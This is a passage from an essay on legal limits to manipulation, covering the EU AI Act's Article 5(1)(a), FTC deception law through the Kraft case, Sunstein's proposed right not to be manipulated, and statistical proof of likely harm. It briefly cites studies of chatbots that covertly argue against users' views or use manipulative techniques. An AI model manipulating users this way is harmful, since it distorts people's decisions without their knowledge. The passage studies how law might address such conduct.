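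As in consumer law, the authority normally considers the average individual in the group that the system affects. The European Commission allows it to look at particular people instead when the manipulation is highly personalised. This exception could matter a great deal when a scam ruins one person in 10,000, because the average would hardly change but the authority could still examine how the scam affected that person.

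The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The harm requirement excludes some influence that philosophers would call manipulative. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the users benefit.

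It is less clear whether political persuasion causes the kind of harm the law requires. The European Commission recognises that manipulation can impair the way people form opinions, but the main harms it lists are to health, safety and finances, and it adds wider harm to society only as a possibility. A chatbot that secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, might not significantly harm any of them, even if it changed their minds.

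### Sunstein's right and ordinary persuasion

Sunstein argues in his 2025 book for a right not to be manipulated. He compares some manipulators to thieves, because they take people's money or time without their real consent. He thinks that if the law forbids taking money by force or by lying, it should also forbid some ways of taking it by manipulation.

The obvious objection to a general right is that it would be too vague. A law against influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection might cover an ageing father's hints that he won't live much longer, a charity's photograph of a starving child, and most perfume advertisements. Few people would want a court to decide which of these went too far, and speakers couldn't predict how it would rule.

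The law already uses vague words, such as "reasonable" and "material", which judges make clearer case by case. But a deception case usually depends on a fact, such as the amount of calcium in Kraft's cheese, which chemists could measure. There is no comparable way to measure how much guilt a father may fairly make his child feel.

Vague rules can also change how people try to persuade each other. Kraft argued that if companies couldn't predict how the FTC would read factual comparisons, they would switch to "feel good" advertisements that say little about the product. The court wasn't convinced that this would happen in cases as clear as Kraft's. But if a vague ban on manipulation did have that effect, it would defeat its supporters' purpose by giving consumers fewer reasons and more appeals to emotion.

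To avoid vagueness, Sunstein would start by banning particular practices. The beach hotel's compulsory fee is a good candidate because an official can easily check it. Another might be a subscription that takes one click to start and an hour on the phone to cancel. Such rules amount to a list of tactics that also specifies the relevant facts. They are predictable, but companies can invent practices that aren't on the list.

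The European Commission tries to protect ordinary persuasion differently. It describes lawful persuasion as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and respects their autonomy, and it allows appeals to emotion. These standards are also vague, but breaking them violates Article 5(1)(a) only if the other conditions are also met, including significant harm. The father's words and the perfume advertisement would not violate it even if an AI system had written them.

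### Proof about a type of message

The FTC, the EU directive and the AI Act all allow an authority to act on what is *likely* to happen. The authority therefore doesn't have to show what a particular person would have believed without the message, which nobody can observe. It can instead use evidence about how messages of that type affect people in general.

Suppose 25% of the people who saw an advertisement hold a false belief about a product, compared with 5% of similar people who didn't see it. Among 10,000 customers who saw it, about 2,500 would hold the belief. If the advertisement didn't correct anyone, about 500 of them would have held it anyway, so it misled about 2,000. The authority wouldn't know which 2,000, but it wouldn't need to know to stop the advertisement. If one of the 2,500 asked for compensation, the same figures would show only an 80% chance that the advertisement had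 misled her.

A type is easier to define for an advertisement than for a chatbot. Kraft showed the same few advertisements to the whole country, so the FTC could examine exactly what consumers had seen. A chatbot writes something new for each user, so Article 5(1)(a) applies to the AI system rather than to a single message. An authority could read a random sample of the chatbot's conversations to find out how often it uses manipulative techniques. But Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies showed that using these techniques more often need not change many more beliefs. The sample could therefore show that the chatbot uses manipulative techniques, but it would be weak evidence that they were likely to distort anyone's decisions.
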